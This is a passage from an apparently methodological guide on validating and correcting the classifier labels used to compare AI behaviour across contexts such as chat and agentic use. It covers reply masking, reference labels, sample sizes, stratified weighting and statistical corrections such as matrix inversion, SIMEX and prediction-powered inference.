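The first message contained most of the information available from the user's side. The large drop after masking is partly desirable, because replies can reveal which AI model wrote them, and a context label should not depend on the model. But a collection is not the same thing as a deployment context, and a first message may be less useful for predicting whether a session will become agentic.

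A user's other conversations can supply some of the missing information. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) reports that its classifier performed substantially better when it also received a summary of the user's conversations. To exclude the AI's behaviour, such a summary should use only messages the user wrote before the conversation being labelled. It would not help with new users, who have no earlier messages to summarise.

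### Masking and swapping the replies

Masking replaces each of the AI's replies with a placeholder and keeps all the user's messages. This preserves later requests that a label based only on the first message would miss, but users' messages can also reveal what the AI did ("Why did you delete that?"). In Suh and Chang's simulated conversations, they revealed little. With the replies masked, a classifier identified the AI model in 36.6% of conversations with several user messages, just above the 33.3% expected by chance. Real users may react more strongly than simulated ones, especially when an agent has changed their files.

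Labelling the same conversations with and without the replies also tests for behaviour-dependent error. Suppose the classifier in the invented log is right 75% of the time when the replies are masked, whatever the AI did. The measured rate is then the correct 30% under both labels, even though the classifier is less accurate than before. Lower accuracy alone could not explain this change, because if the original 17-point gap had been a real difference shrunk by random errors, it would still be about 14 points with the masked labels. The drawback of masking is that it lowers λ to 0.50.

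In a swap, an analyst replaces one reply in which the AI acts with one in which it asks a question, or the reverse, and labels the conversation again with the user's messages unchanged. In the invented log, replacing an action with a question would lower the chance of an "agentic" label by 20 percentage points. To test whether style affects the label, an analyst could exchange replies between two AI systems that behaved in the same way.

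A swapped reply may not fit the messages that follow it. Cutting the transcript after the swap avoids this, but the test then leaves out evidence from later turns. A rewrite can also remove more than the intended cue. When Yue and Vance changed the pronouns in comments that the crowd had called toxic, Haiku flagged 65% of them, down from 74%, and no human judged the edited versions.

A small effect from swapping does not prove that the labels are sound. When Haiku also saw the comment being answered, rewriting the pronouns in both comments removed only 25% of the false rise. But comparing replies with the same number of second-person words removed most of the rise in false positives. The second-person words were therefore partly a marker for something else in the exchange that the rewriting did not change.

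### Using different models to label and score

If one model both labels the context and scores the behaviour, a single misreading can cause errors in both. For example, the model might misread "I can move the meeting" as a completed action, then score the AI as having acted and label the conversation "agentic". Using a different model for each job makes this less likely, but both models then need checking.

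Using different models to label the context and score the behaviour does not fix the error in the main example, where every behaviour score was correct and the label depended on what the AI really did. Different models may also respond to the same cues. Yue and Vance tested seven language models from several developers, and all seven wrongly flagged comments with many second-person words more often than comments with none. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* uses two models from the Qwen family, a larger one to label the first message and a smaller one to score what users do after a reply. Showing the labelling model only the first message probably protects the labels more than using a different model does.

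Withholding the AI's replies from the classifier is safer than telling it to disregard them. Such an instruction is easy to add, but it may not work. When Yue and Vance told Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic, the false rise grew by 0.26 points per level. Letting the model reason at length before answering added 0.83.

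## Validating the labels

Hiding the AI's replies from a classifier removes one source of error, but it does not show how many labels are still wrong. To find out, an analyst compares a sample of the labels with reference labels, which the analyst treats as correct for the test. The steps are to define the contexts, choose a source of reference labels, draw a sample, have it labelled blind, estimate the error matrix, and break the results down by subgroup.

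### Writing down the definitions

A label's definition should cover borderline cases before labelling begins. If "agentic" means that the AI works outside the conversation, the analyst has to decide whether a web search counts, and whether a session counts when the user asked for an action and the AI replied with a question. The analyst should decide the second case by what the user requested, so that the behaviour under study does not influence the reference labels.

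Annotators and the classifier should work from the same written definitions, or some of their disagreements will come from differences in wording. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of psychological risk factors in chatbot conversations, the labelling model and the human annotator used the same fixed specifications. The annotator's screen showed each definition, its exceptions, and examples that did and didn't qualify.

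Definitions and prompts usually need revising, and the conversations used to revise them can't also be used to test them. Chatterji and colleagues used 46 messages to choose OpenAI's prompts and models, then tested them on a separate set. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), which classified messages between players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, developed its coding rules on half of the validation data and tested them once on the other half. In a deployment log, all of one user's conversations should go in the same set, either for revision or for testing, because they may be near-copies of one another.

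### Human annotators as the reference

OpenAI's test set consisted of 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Three in-house annotators labelled each message, and the label that most of them chose became the reference. A senior annotator broke ties.

| Label | Mean κ between two annotators | κ between model and plurality | 95% interval for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
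| Work or not | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.72–0.92 |
| Asking, Doing or Expressing | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.64–0.83 |
| Topic | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.46–0.65 |

The model has a higher kappa than the annotators on every label, but its kappas measure agreement with the plurality of three annotators, while theirs measure agreement with one another. A plurality of three people is more accurate than one person, because two can outvote the other's mistake. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) gives this as the likely reason its judge model agreed with averaged human ratings better than the annotators agreed with each other.

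A rough calculation for the work label assumes that half the messages are for work and that annotators make independent errors equally often in both directions. A kappa of 0.66 between two annotators then means that each mislabels about 9% of messages. The plurality of three mislabels about 2.5%, and a fourth annotator of the same quality would reach a kappa of 0.77 against it. The model's kappa of 0.83 should therefore be compared with 0.77 rather than 0.66, and 0.77 lies well inside the model's interval. The classifier is probably about as good as a careful person at this task, but 149 messages are too few to show that it is better.

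The wide intervals also leave it uncertain how much the labels shrink a context effect. If we take kappa as a rough guide to λ, the work labels would preserve between 52% and 85% of the context variance, and the topic labels between 21% and 42%.

The model confused Asking with Doing, and Seeking Information with Practical Guidance. It used the labels Practical Guidance, Multimedia and Other more often than the annotators did, and Seeking Information, Technical Help and Self-Expression less often. A study of behaviour in Technical Help would therefore miss some of the relevant messages.

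Some of the disagreements may not be classifier errors. The annotators did not see the assistant's replies, and they received the earlier part of the conversation as a one-sentence summary of at most 25 words, written by a language model instructed to omit identifying details. One example in the summary prompt is a user rewriting an email to neighbours about plumbing. If that user manages the building for a living and the summary omits it, annotators would label the email personal. The classifier, which receives up to ten earlier messages, might correctly label it work, and the test would count this as an error. The test can also count a wrong label as correct, if the summary and the classifier get the conversation wrong in the same way and the annotators rely on the summary.

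The test messages also came from another service, WildChat, which gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in order to collect their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, found that WildChat's mix of tasks differed significantly from that of Anthropic's Claude.ai, partly because so many WildChat users wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney. ChatGPT's traffic may differ from WildChat's just as much. Label purity depends on the mix of conversations, so a test on WildChat can't establish the purity of OpenAI's labels. The test's error rates for each context apply to ChatGPT only if messages in that context are about equally hard to classify on both services.

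### System records as the reference

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) checked its labels against automatic system records. A model read the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and sorted them into nine kinds of work, such as building something new, fixing something broken or analysing data. In the records, more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code had added or deleted at least one line of code.

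These records exist for every session and don't depend on anyone's reading of a transcript. But the 90% covers only the sessions that received a code label. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sessions, 560 have a code label, and 504 of those (90%) show code changes. If only 44 of the other 440 sessions changed code, the labels separate the two groups well. If 396 of them did (also 90%), labels assigned at random would have passed the same check. Anthropic reports that its classifiers track the records in the expected directions, which makes the second case unlikely, but the 90% figure alone doesn't rule it out.

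The records also don't distinguish between kinds of code work. Building and fixing both change lines of code, so a classifier that swapped the two every time would score just as well. This affects one of the study's main findings, that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in about seven months. The telemetry is evidence that these sessions involved code, but not that they involved fixing it.

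Not every mismatch is a labelling error. If a user asks Claude to find a bug and Claude finds none, the session was still an attempt at fixing, even though no code changed.

A more complete test would use products that each serve a single context. An analyst could mix conversations from a chat-only product with sessions from a coding agent, hide from the classifier which product each came from, and calculate both rows of the error matrix from thousands of cases with little effort. The test would probably overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the hardest conversations to classify occur in products that offer both kinds of use.

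Anthropic also compared its classifiers with what it calls a strong reference model, which gave the same answer in the majority of sessions. It cautions that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. The concern is fair, but a second model is a doubtful replacement because models share mistakes. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested 14 language models as validators, and 26% of the invalid labels got past all 14, so even a unanimous panel can be wrong. Current models may do better than those tested, which included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

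### Constructed conversations as the reference

An analyst can also write or generate conversations for a chosen context, and so know the right label in advance. Tamkin and colleagues did this to test Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns in how people use its models. Clio summarises each conversation, groups similar summaries into clusters and assigns the clusters to broader categories.

The researchers listed 20 broad categories, such as financial planning. Claude generated narrower topics within each, wrote prompts on those topics in 15 languages, and continued each conversation as if it were answering a real user. Clio put 94% of the resulting 19,476 conversations in the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

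The paper describes this as reconstructing the distribution of topics. Individual labels can be wrong even when the distribution is correct, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the first log of the running example, the classifier labelled 500 conversations "chat" and 500 "agentic", which matches the true totals, yet 200 of the labels were wrong. These labels give the correct share of agentic use, but an analyst who used them to compare behaviour between the contexts would find a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

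Clio's result appears stronger than matching totals, since the figures by language cover all 19,476 conversations. However, each conversation gets its category from its cluster, so if a cluster contains 90 conversations about programming and 10 about data analysis, all 100 are likely to be counted as programming. A small context that resembles a large one could lose most of its conversations this way while overall accuracy stayed high.

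Generated conversations are also tidier than real ones because Claude wrote each around a single topic, so they can't reveal the main problem reviewers found in Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations. When a long conversation covered several topics, the summary sometimes left out part of what the user had asked for. Of the 200 conversations, 100 were chosen at random, and seven of their summaries were inaccurate.

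A separate manual check covered 5,904 cluster assignments from real use. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. This is more useful evidence for a study of behaviour than the 94%, because it comes from checking individual real conversations. But it measures only purity within the small clusters, not how many conversations were left out of a cluster they belonged in.

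Even a constructed label can be wrong. On a second synthetic set, about harmful subjects such as drug manufacturing, Clio's accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's reluctance to write such material, which lowered the quality of the conversations. Someone should therefore read a sample of any generated set before it is used as a reference.

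### Getting access to the conversations

To produce human reference labels, somebody has to read the conversations, and providers restrict who may do so. This is probably why OpenAI's researchers tested their classifiers on WildChat. In a pilot with outside research groups, Anthropic kept all raw conversations on its own servers and gave the groups only aggregated results.

One way round this is to recruit users who agree to let researchers read their conversations. These volunteers may use the AI differently from people who refuse, especially for sensitive subjects. If they come from the product under study, the analyst can at least compare them with its other users on recorded features such as language, session length and enabled tools, and give more weight to under-represented kinds of session.

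A provider's own reviewers can check the labels against real conversations. Anthropic lets a small number of employees see conversation data for limited purposes, such as enforcing its usage policy or auditing its safety systems, and the Clio team's manual review included real Claude.ai conversations. Outsiders have to trust these reviewers, so a reasonable compromise is for outside researchers to write the protocol and for the provider to carry it out and release the counts. An error matrix contains only aggregate counts, so it reveals no conversation, although a minimum group size for published results could hide the counts for a rare context.

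Users can also confirm labels themselves, and they know things that no annotator can observe, such as whether an email was for work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used this approach for a different quantity in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). A model read coding transcripts and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. Four staff members then estimated the times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated eight more from the resulting code changes and issues. On average, the model's estimates were within a factor of two to three of the human ones. For context labels, a single question at the end of a session ("Was this for work?") would be enough.

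The disadvantage is that few people answer, and they may not be typical. Chatterji and colleagues had this problem when checking a classifier that predicts whether users were satisfied. It barely agreed with human annotators (κ = 0.14), so they compared it with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings attached to about 60,000 messages. After a thumbs-up, the classifier was 9.5 times more likely to output "good" than "bad". After a thumbs-down, it output the two about equally often. The classifier therefore recognises satisfaction far better than dissatisfaction, which the kappa had not shown. But 86% of the ratings were positive, which may reflect who clicks the button more than how satisfied people are.

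### How many conversations to check

The number of conversations depends on how precisely the analyst needs to know the error rate. If e is the expected error rate and m the margin of error on either side, a 95% confidence interval requires approximately

n = 1.96² × e(1 − e) / m²

For an error rate of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384.

| Expected error rate | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 5 points |
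|---|---|---|
| 5% | 203 | 73 |
| 10% | 384 | 138 |
| 20% | 683 | 246 |

The analyst needs this many conversations in every cell, meaning every combination of true context and observer for which they want a separate error rate. Two contexts and three observers make six cells, so an error rate of 10% and a margin of 3 points require about 2,300 conversations in total. If an observer's two contexts are equally common, the analyst would then know λ to within about 4 points, for instance between 0.76 and 0.84.

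A random sample the size of OpenAI's falls far short of this for a rare context. If a context makes up 5% of traffic, 149 random messages contain about seven from it. Even if the classifier labels all seven correctly, its error rate on such messages could plausibly be as high as 35%, because a classifier with that error rate would label all seven correctly about one time in twenty. Finding 384 messages from the same context at random would mean labelling about 7,700.

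*A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports no separate accuracy for labels with fewer than 25 segments in its validation sample, because they are too sparse to score reliably. That minimum is sensible, but an estimate based on 25 conversations is still imprecise. If the true error rate is 10%, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points.

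The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely if one user pastes the same kind of report into twenty conversations. Sampling only one conversation per user avoids this problem.

### Sampling rare contexts more heavily

A stratified sample can include enough rare cases without including thousands of common ones. The analyst divides the log into groups, called strata, and draws a larger fraction from the rarer groups. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), which classified events in which US administrations commented on monetary policy, used a stratified sample because a random one would have contained too few of the less common types.

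Nobody knows a conversation's true context before checking it, so the analyst has to stratify the sample by something already available, usually the classifier's own label. This biases the raw results, but the analyst can correct the bias if the sampling fractions are known. For example, in a log of 9,000 chats and 1,000 agentic conversations, a classifier that is right 80% of the time in each context labels 2,600 conversations "agentic" and 7,400 "chat". The analyst checks one in ten of those labelled "agentic" and one in twenty of those labelled "chat".

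| Assigned label | In the log | Checked | Truly agentic | Truly chat | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 2,600 | 260 | 80 | 180 | 10 |
| Chat | 7,400 | 370 | 10 | 360 | 20 |

Each checked conversation represents 10 or 20 in the log, so the analyst multiplies by these weights before calculating the classifier's accuracy. With the weights, the classifier correctly labels 800 of 1,000 agentic conversations and 7,200 of 9,000 chats, or 80% of each. Without them, the sample gives incorrect rates of 89% for agentic conversations (80 of 90) and 67% for chats (360 of 540).

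Published validation figures often come from samples like this, but without the weights. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) checked ten messages its model had flagged and ten random ones for each of its codes, 560 in all, and found 77.9% accuracy. Because flagged messages are overrepresented in that sample, accuracy across the logs could be quite different. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* describes its 92.4% as agreement under targeted sampling rather than accuracy in the population.

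The weighted estimate is still imprecise because the figure of 200 missed agentic conversations rests on only ten found in the sample. With ordinary sampling error, the share of agentic conversations that the classifier finds could be anywhere from 71% to 91%. The analyst can make the estimate more precise by putting "chat" conversations that show signs of agentic use, such as tool calls or unusual length, in a separate stratum and checking a larger fraction of them.

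When a context is very rare, researchers may be able to check every conversation that carries the label. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, two researchers read all the messages that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts (62%), and used only the confirmed messages in their analysis. This removes the false positives but does not find messages that the model missed.

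### Labelling blind

Annotators who can see the classifier's label may simply accept it, which makes the classifier look more accurate than it is. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, a second expert labelled 100 responses without seeing the model's labels or the first expert's. Annotators should also not know the behaviour scores, the observer or the name of the AI system. When *Playing Against the Machine* used Claude Opus 5 to code its messages as an additional check, the model received no information about the experimental condition, the players' identities or the outcomes.

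Annotators may need to see more of the conversation than the classifier does. In the study of delusional spirals, both had the target message and the three before it. This is a fair test of how well the classifier labels the text it receives, but if the decisive message came earlier, both will miss it and the error matrix will not show the mistake. An analyst who wants to know how many labels are wrong should give annotators the whole conversation for at least part of the sample. The AI's replies could then sway their judgment, so annotators can first record a label based on the user's messages alone.

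### When the annotators disagree

Some conversations have no settled label. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the kappa for one of the main labels was 0.54 between the two experts and 0.52 between expert and model. The paper takes this as a sign that the distinction itself is difficult. That is plausible, but similar kappas don't show that the experts disagreed with each other on the same responses where they disagreed with the model.

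The remedy for disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. Annotators who lack information need to see more of the conversation, and those who read the definition differently need a clearer one. If a session contains both chat and agentic work, the analyst can allow two labels or split the session. If annotators disagree over a distinction the study is unlikely to need, the analyst can merge the labels. In OpenAI's test of its 332 work activities, for example, one annotator might file a request for a short story under "Develop news, entertainment, or artistic content" and another under "Write material for artistic or commercial purposes", a difference that is unlikely to matter in a study of behaviour.

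If no remedy works, the context cannot be used. *Playing Against the Machine* did not interpret one rare category because neither the classifier nor the two human coders agreed on it above chance.

Annotators, like the classifier, should be able to answer "unclear". Suppose they mark 20 of 100 conversations as unclear, and the classifier matches their label on 72 of the other 80. Its accuracy is 90%, but only on the conversations that annotators could label. The effect of dropping the unclear conversations depends on what they contain. In OpenAI's test of work activities, the ambiguous cases were mostly greetings and empty prompts, which a study of agents could drop without much loss. If the unclear cases were instead sessions in which the AI acted on a vague request, dropping them could remove the most interesting behaviour.

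A latent-class model offers a way to estimate error rates without a reference label at all. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979, for medical records in which several clinicians had questioned the same patient. It treats the true context as unknown and proceeds in rounds:

1. Take the majority label as a first guess at each conversation's true context.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these guesses to estimate that annotator's error matrix.
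3. Use the error matrices to recalculate the probability of each true context, so that reliable annotators count for more.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the figures stop changing.

With two contexts, the method needs at least three annotators. Two annotators can produce four combinations of labels, but only three of the four frequencies are independent, which is too few to estimate the model's five unknowns (the share of agentic conversations and two error rates for each annotator). Three annotators give seven independent frequencies, enough to estimate the seven unknowns the model then has.

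The standard model assumes that annotators' errors are independent within a true context. Suppose instead that one conversation in ten looks to every annotator as if it belonged to the other context, and that each annotator also misjudges the appearance of 10% of all conversations. Each annotator is then wrong 18% of the time. But the labels look exactly like those of independent annotators who are wrong 10% of the time, so the model's estimate of the error rate would be 10%.

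Shared mistakes of this kind are a particular risk when all the annotators are language models. In *Jawboning the Fed*, pairs of language models agreed on 82% to 84% of the events, compared with 67% to 68% for pairs of people. A latent-class model would therefore estimate that the language models are more accurate. They may be, but misreading events in the same way would also raise their agreement. Adding human annotators, or a few hundred conversations whose context is known, gives the analyst some way to distinguish accuracy from shared error.

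### Reporting the error matrix by subgroup

The most useful result to publish is the error matrix, as counts, with the sampling weights. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) summarises agreement with three coefficients chosen for labels that are sparse and differ in how common they are. These are F1, which combines purity with the share of true cases found, the Matthews correlation between the two sets of labels, and Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently from kappa. For the earlier log of 900 chats and 100 agentic conversations, F1 for the agentic label is 0.44, the Matthews correlation 0.41, AC1 0.72 and kappa 0.35. A reader could judge the same labels good or poor depending on which coefficient a paper reports, and no single coefficient is enough to recover the error matrix.

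The analyst then repeats the matrix for each observer and, where there are enough cases, for each language, product and period, because an overall figure can hide large differences. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) used a classifier to mark users' messages to an AI as collaborative or directive, and reports its kappa separately for three tasks: 0.40 for writing outreach messages, about 0.20 for generating images and 0.22 for devising acronyms.

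The same study gave users different descriptions of the AI, and the classifier did not know which description a user had read. Its error rates could still differ between the groups if the description changed how people worded their messages and some wordings are harder to classify. The paper's conclusion that the errors must be distributed identically across the groups, and so could shrink differences but not create them, therefore does not follow. A separate error matrix for each group would show whether the error rates differ.

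*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) makes a similar argument about customer-service logs at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Its labels had an accuracy above 85% and a kappa above 0.8, and the paper considers the remaining errors more likely to be random noise than systematic bias. However, one of its examples suggests bias. The model rated a customer's complaint as neutral because it began with "Hello". If customers who start politely also respond differently to the service, this error is related to the outcome.

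Because errors can depend on the behaviour being measured, the analyst should also report them by score level within each true context. In the earlier log, acting without asking made an "agentic" label more likely. Splitting those results by behaviour alone would not show this, because the classifier was right 80% of the time whether the AI acted or asked. The difference in accuracy, 90% versus 70%, appears only within each true context.

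This extra split doubles the number of cells to twelve (two contexts, three observers and two score levels). If the error rate is 10%, a margin of error of 3 percentage points in each cell requires about 4,600 conversations in total, and a margin of 5 points requires about 1,660.

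## Correcting the variance estimates

An analyst who knows how often each label is wrong can often recover the true averages from the labelled ones. The simplest correction takes a few lines of arithmetic, but it assumes that the errors are unrelated to behaviour within a true context. Methods without this assumption need more reference labels or a more detailed model of the errors.

### Solving for the true averages

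When the classifier in the running example mislabels 15% of each context, each labelled average is a known mixture of two unknown true averages:

0.85 × chat + 0.15 × agentic = 57

0.15 × chat + 0.85 × agentic = 43

The solution is 60 for chat and 40 for agentic use. A quicker way to find the gap is to subtract one equation from the other, which gives 0.7 × gap = 14, so the true gap is 14 / 0.7 = 20. With more contexts, there is one equation per label, and software solves them by inverting the matrix of purities, which is why the method is called matrix inversion.

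To correct the variance components, the analyst solves the equations for each observer. Observer A's labelled averages of 64.8 and 45.2 become 69 and 41, and observer B's 49.2 and 40.8 become 51 and 39. The context and interaction variances calculated from these four corrected averages are again 100 and 16. The analyst also has to subtract the 51 and 8.16 units that mislabelling had added to the variance within the labels.

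Solving separately for each observer also removes the false interaction between the two unbiased observers whose labels were 95% and 70% pure. Their labelled gaps were 18 and 8 points, and dividing each by that observer's own λ (0.9 and 0.4) gives 20 points for both. Dividing both by the average λ of 0.65 instead gives 27.7 and 12.3 points, which raises the false interaction variance from 6.25 to 14.8.

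If errors depend on behaviour, dividing by λ can enlarge a false difference, as it did with Haiku's toxicity labels. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the analyst can solve separately for each answer. In the invented log with a false gap of 17 points, the AI acted without asking in 300 conversations, and the classifier labelled 180 of them "agentic". Suppose validation shows that, when the AI acts, 90% of agentic conversations and 30% of chats receive that label. If x of the 300 are truly agentic, then

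0.9x + 0.3(300 − x) = 180

so x is 150. The same calculation for the 700 conversations in which the AI asked, with rates of 70% and 10%, gives 350. The AI therefore acted in 150 of 500 agentic conversations and 150 of 500 chats, and the gap is zero.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

The error rate is itself an estimate, so dividing by λ carries its uncertainty into the variance components. The table shows the 95% ranges when the error rate estimated from a random validation sample is 15%. These ranges do not include sampling error in the scores.

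| Conversations checked | Error rate | Corrected gap | Context variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 9.3%–20.7% | 17–24 | 74–143 |
| 1,490 | 13.2%–16.8% | 19–21 | 90–111 |

With 149 conversations, the corrected interaction variance could be from 12 to 23, so an analyst could not tell whether it was about half the observer variance of 25 or almost equal to it.

Dividing by λ also magnifies sampling error in the scores. If the labelled gap has a standard error of 2 points, the corrected gap has one of 2.9. Sampling error also biases the variance estimate upward, because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel once the gap is squared. On average, the squared half-gap between the labelled means would be 50 instead of 49, and dividing by λ² would give a context variance of 102 instead of 100. The analyst can remove this bias by subtracting the half-gap's sampling variance, which is 1 here,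 before dividing.

The same noise distorts the corrected variance far more when λ is close to zero. At an error rate of 45%, λ is 0.1 and the labelled averages are 51 and 49. The average squared half-gap would be 2 instead of 1, so the corrected context variance would be 200, double its true value. A validation sample of 149 would put λ between −0.06 and 0.26. The true gap could then be anything above 7.7 points with chat scoring higher, or anything above 33 points with agentic use scoring higher. At λ = 0, both labels contain the same mix of conversations and the equations have no unique solution.

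A bootstrap can combine the two kinds of uncertainty. The analyst draws conversations at random with replacement, from both the validation sample and the rest of the log, and reruns the whole correction on each draw. After a thousand or more draws, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% interval. Each draw must keep together all scores of one conversation, and all conversations from one user if they resemble each other.

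### Giving a conversation partial membership

Many classifiers can report a probability for each context instead of a single label. Using these probabilities to divide each conversation between contexts shrinks the measured gap further, because it mixes the contexts a second time. If a conversation labelled "chat" counts as 85% chat and 15% agentic, the average for chat becomes 0.85 × 57 + 0.15 × 43 = 54.9 and the average for agentic use becomes 45.1. The gap is then 9.8 points, down from the uncorrected 14.

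Using the probability as a predictor of the score avoids the problem. As the probability of chat rises from 0.15 to 0.85, the average score rises from 43 to 57. That is 14 points over a range of 0.70, or 20 points over the full range from 0 to 1.

This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 85% of the conversations with a stated probability of 0.85 are chats. If an overconfident classifier of the same accuracy reported 0.95 and 0.05, the estimated gap would be 14 / 0.90, or 15.6 points. If it were too cautious and reported 0.75 and 0.25, the estimate would be 28 points. Analysts should check the stated probabilities against reference labels and replace any that are wrong with the shares found in the validation sample. The probabilities are still worth keeping, because *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping a language model's full set of probabilities, rather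 than only its top label, can materially affect the precision of estimates corrected with human labels.

Dividing conversations between contexts gives the right averages if the probabilities are based on scores as well as labels. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points within each context, and a conversation labelled "agentic" scores 62. Based on its label alone, it has a 15% chance of being a chat. But a score of 62 is about 11 times as likely in chat as in agentic use, which raises that chance to 66%.

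### Likelihood methods and multiple imputation

This calculation needs the true averages, which are what the analyst wants to find. A maximum likelihood method estimates the averages and the probabilities together. For a conversation without a reference label, it adds up the possibilities:

P(scores, label) = sum over contexts of P(context) × P(scores | context) × P(label | context, scores)

P(context) is how common each context is. P(scores | context) is the mixed model, with its observer, interaction and conversation effects. P(label | context, scores) is the error model, which includes the scores because errors may depend on behaviour. For a conversation with a reference label, only the term for that context remains. Software then searches for the parameter values that make all the scores and labels most probable.

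In a crossed design, "scores" means all observers' scores for the conversation. Summing over contexts separately for A and B would allow the same conversation to be a chat when A scores it and agentic when B does.

Multiple imputation instead fills in the missing contexts at random, according to their probabilities, and repeats this to produce several complete datasets. The analyst runs the decomposition on each dataset and pools the results. The differences between datasets reflect the uncertainty about the contexts. If the random draws use the labels but not the scores, the gap again averages about 9.8 points and the context variance about 24, less than half the uncorrected 49.

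TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared four corrections in simulations. Each simulated study had 1,000 to 10,000 observations, 100 to 400 of them labelled by humans, and a classifier that was 72% to 74% accurate. In a balanced pair of contexts, 72% accuracy would mean a λ of only 0.44. The table shows whether each method recovered the true effect when the classifier labelled a predictor, as a context classifier does.

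| Method | Random errors | Errors related to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration (predicts the true label, then combines the result with the human-labelled estimate) | Yes | No |
| Pseudo-likelihood (plugs in summary error rates) | No | No |
| Multiple imputation | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum likelihood | Yes | Yes |

When the classifier's errors were related to the outcome, the uncorrected estimate had the wrong sign. Calibration was nearly as bad when few observations had human labels. Imputation gave less precise estimates than maximum likelihood in both conditions. When the classifier labelled the outcome instead of a predictor, only maximum likelihood worked reliably. This case matters if a model also assigns the behaviour scores.

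Maximum likelihood depends on a good error model. When TeBlunthuis and colleagues left out a variable that affected the errors, the estimated effect of the mislabelled predictor stayed close to the truth, but the estimated effect of the other predictor was biased. The method was also biased, and its intervals became unreliable, when outcomes were strongly non-normal and the errors were related to them. For context labels, the error model should therefore include anything likely to affect the classifier, such as conversation length, language and observer.

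The simulations covered linear and logistic regression with two predictors, so they don't show how well these methods estimate variance components. Summing over an unknown context inside a mixed model is a natural extension, but anyone who tries it should first test the program on simulated conversations with known variance components.

The validation sample can also show whether the more complicated correction is necessary. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest testing whether the outcome, here the behaviour score, helps to predict the classifier's label once the true label is known. If it does, the classifier's errors depend on behaviour, and matrix inversion with a single error matrix is unreliable. A small validation sample may miss this dependence.

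### Adding more errors and extrapolating back

SIMEX (simulation extrapolation) corrects for errors by adding more simulated error to the data, then extrapolating back to the case of no error. *Simulation-free extrapolation for misspecified models induced by categorizing an error-prone continuous covariate* (2025) credits the original method to Stefanski and Cook in 1995 and the version for misclassified categories to Küchenhoff and colleagues in 2006.

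In the running example, the analyst would randomly switch another 15% of the labels, which reduces the gap from 14 to 9.8 points, and then to 6.9 points if repeated. Each round multiplies the gap by 0.7, so going back one round means dividing 14 by 0.7, which gives 20 points.

The analyst has to choose a curve to extend back to zero error. A straight line through the gaps of 14 and 9.8 points gives 18.2, and a quadratic curve through all three gaps gives 19.5. Extrapolating the context variance directly is worse, because the variance falls more steeply than the gap. A quadratic curve through the variances of 49, 24 and 11.8 gives 87, while squaring half of the 19.5-point gap gives 95.

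SIMEX needs only an error matrix, so an analyst can use it without individual reference labels. It also works with any existing program for mixed models, which runs on each altered set of labels. But it assumes that errors are unrelated to behaviour, so it would enlarge the false gap of 17 points to about 28, just as dividing by λ does. TeBlunthuis and colleagues consider SIMEX unnecessarily complicated when human labels are available.

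### Measuring the bias with random reference labels

Design-based supervised learning (DSL) and prediction-powered inference (PPI) use a random sample of reference labels to measure the bias, so they need no model of the errors. A closely related method, Predict-Then-Debias, is the easiest to apply to context labels. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, write its basic form as

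corrected estimate = classifier estimate in the rest of the log + (reference estimate − classifier estimate in the validation sample)

Suppose the gap in the log is 14 points with the classifier's labels. In a random sample of 600 conversations, the gap is 14.8 points with the classifier's labels and 21 with the reference labels. The corrected gap is 14 + (21 − 14.8) = 20.2 points. Part of the sample's chance error affects both sample estimates, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

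The method also handles behaviour-dependent errors. In the log with a false gap of 17 points, the gap in the sample would average 17 points with the classifier's labels and zero with the reference labels, so the corrected gap would average zero.

DSL reaches a similar result by correcting individual labels. Suppose a conversation has an 85% chance of being agentic based on the classifier's evidence, and the analyst checks one conversation in twenty. If the conversation is unchecked, it counts as 0.85. If the analyst checks it and finds that it is agentic, it counts as 0.85 + 0.15 / 0.05 = 3.85. On average, an agentic conversation therefore counts as 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 3.85 = 1, the correct value. A poor prediction makes these values vary more but does not bias their average.

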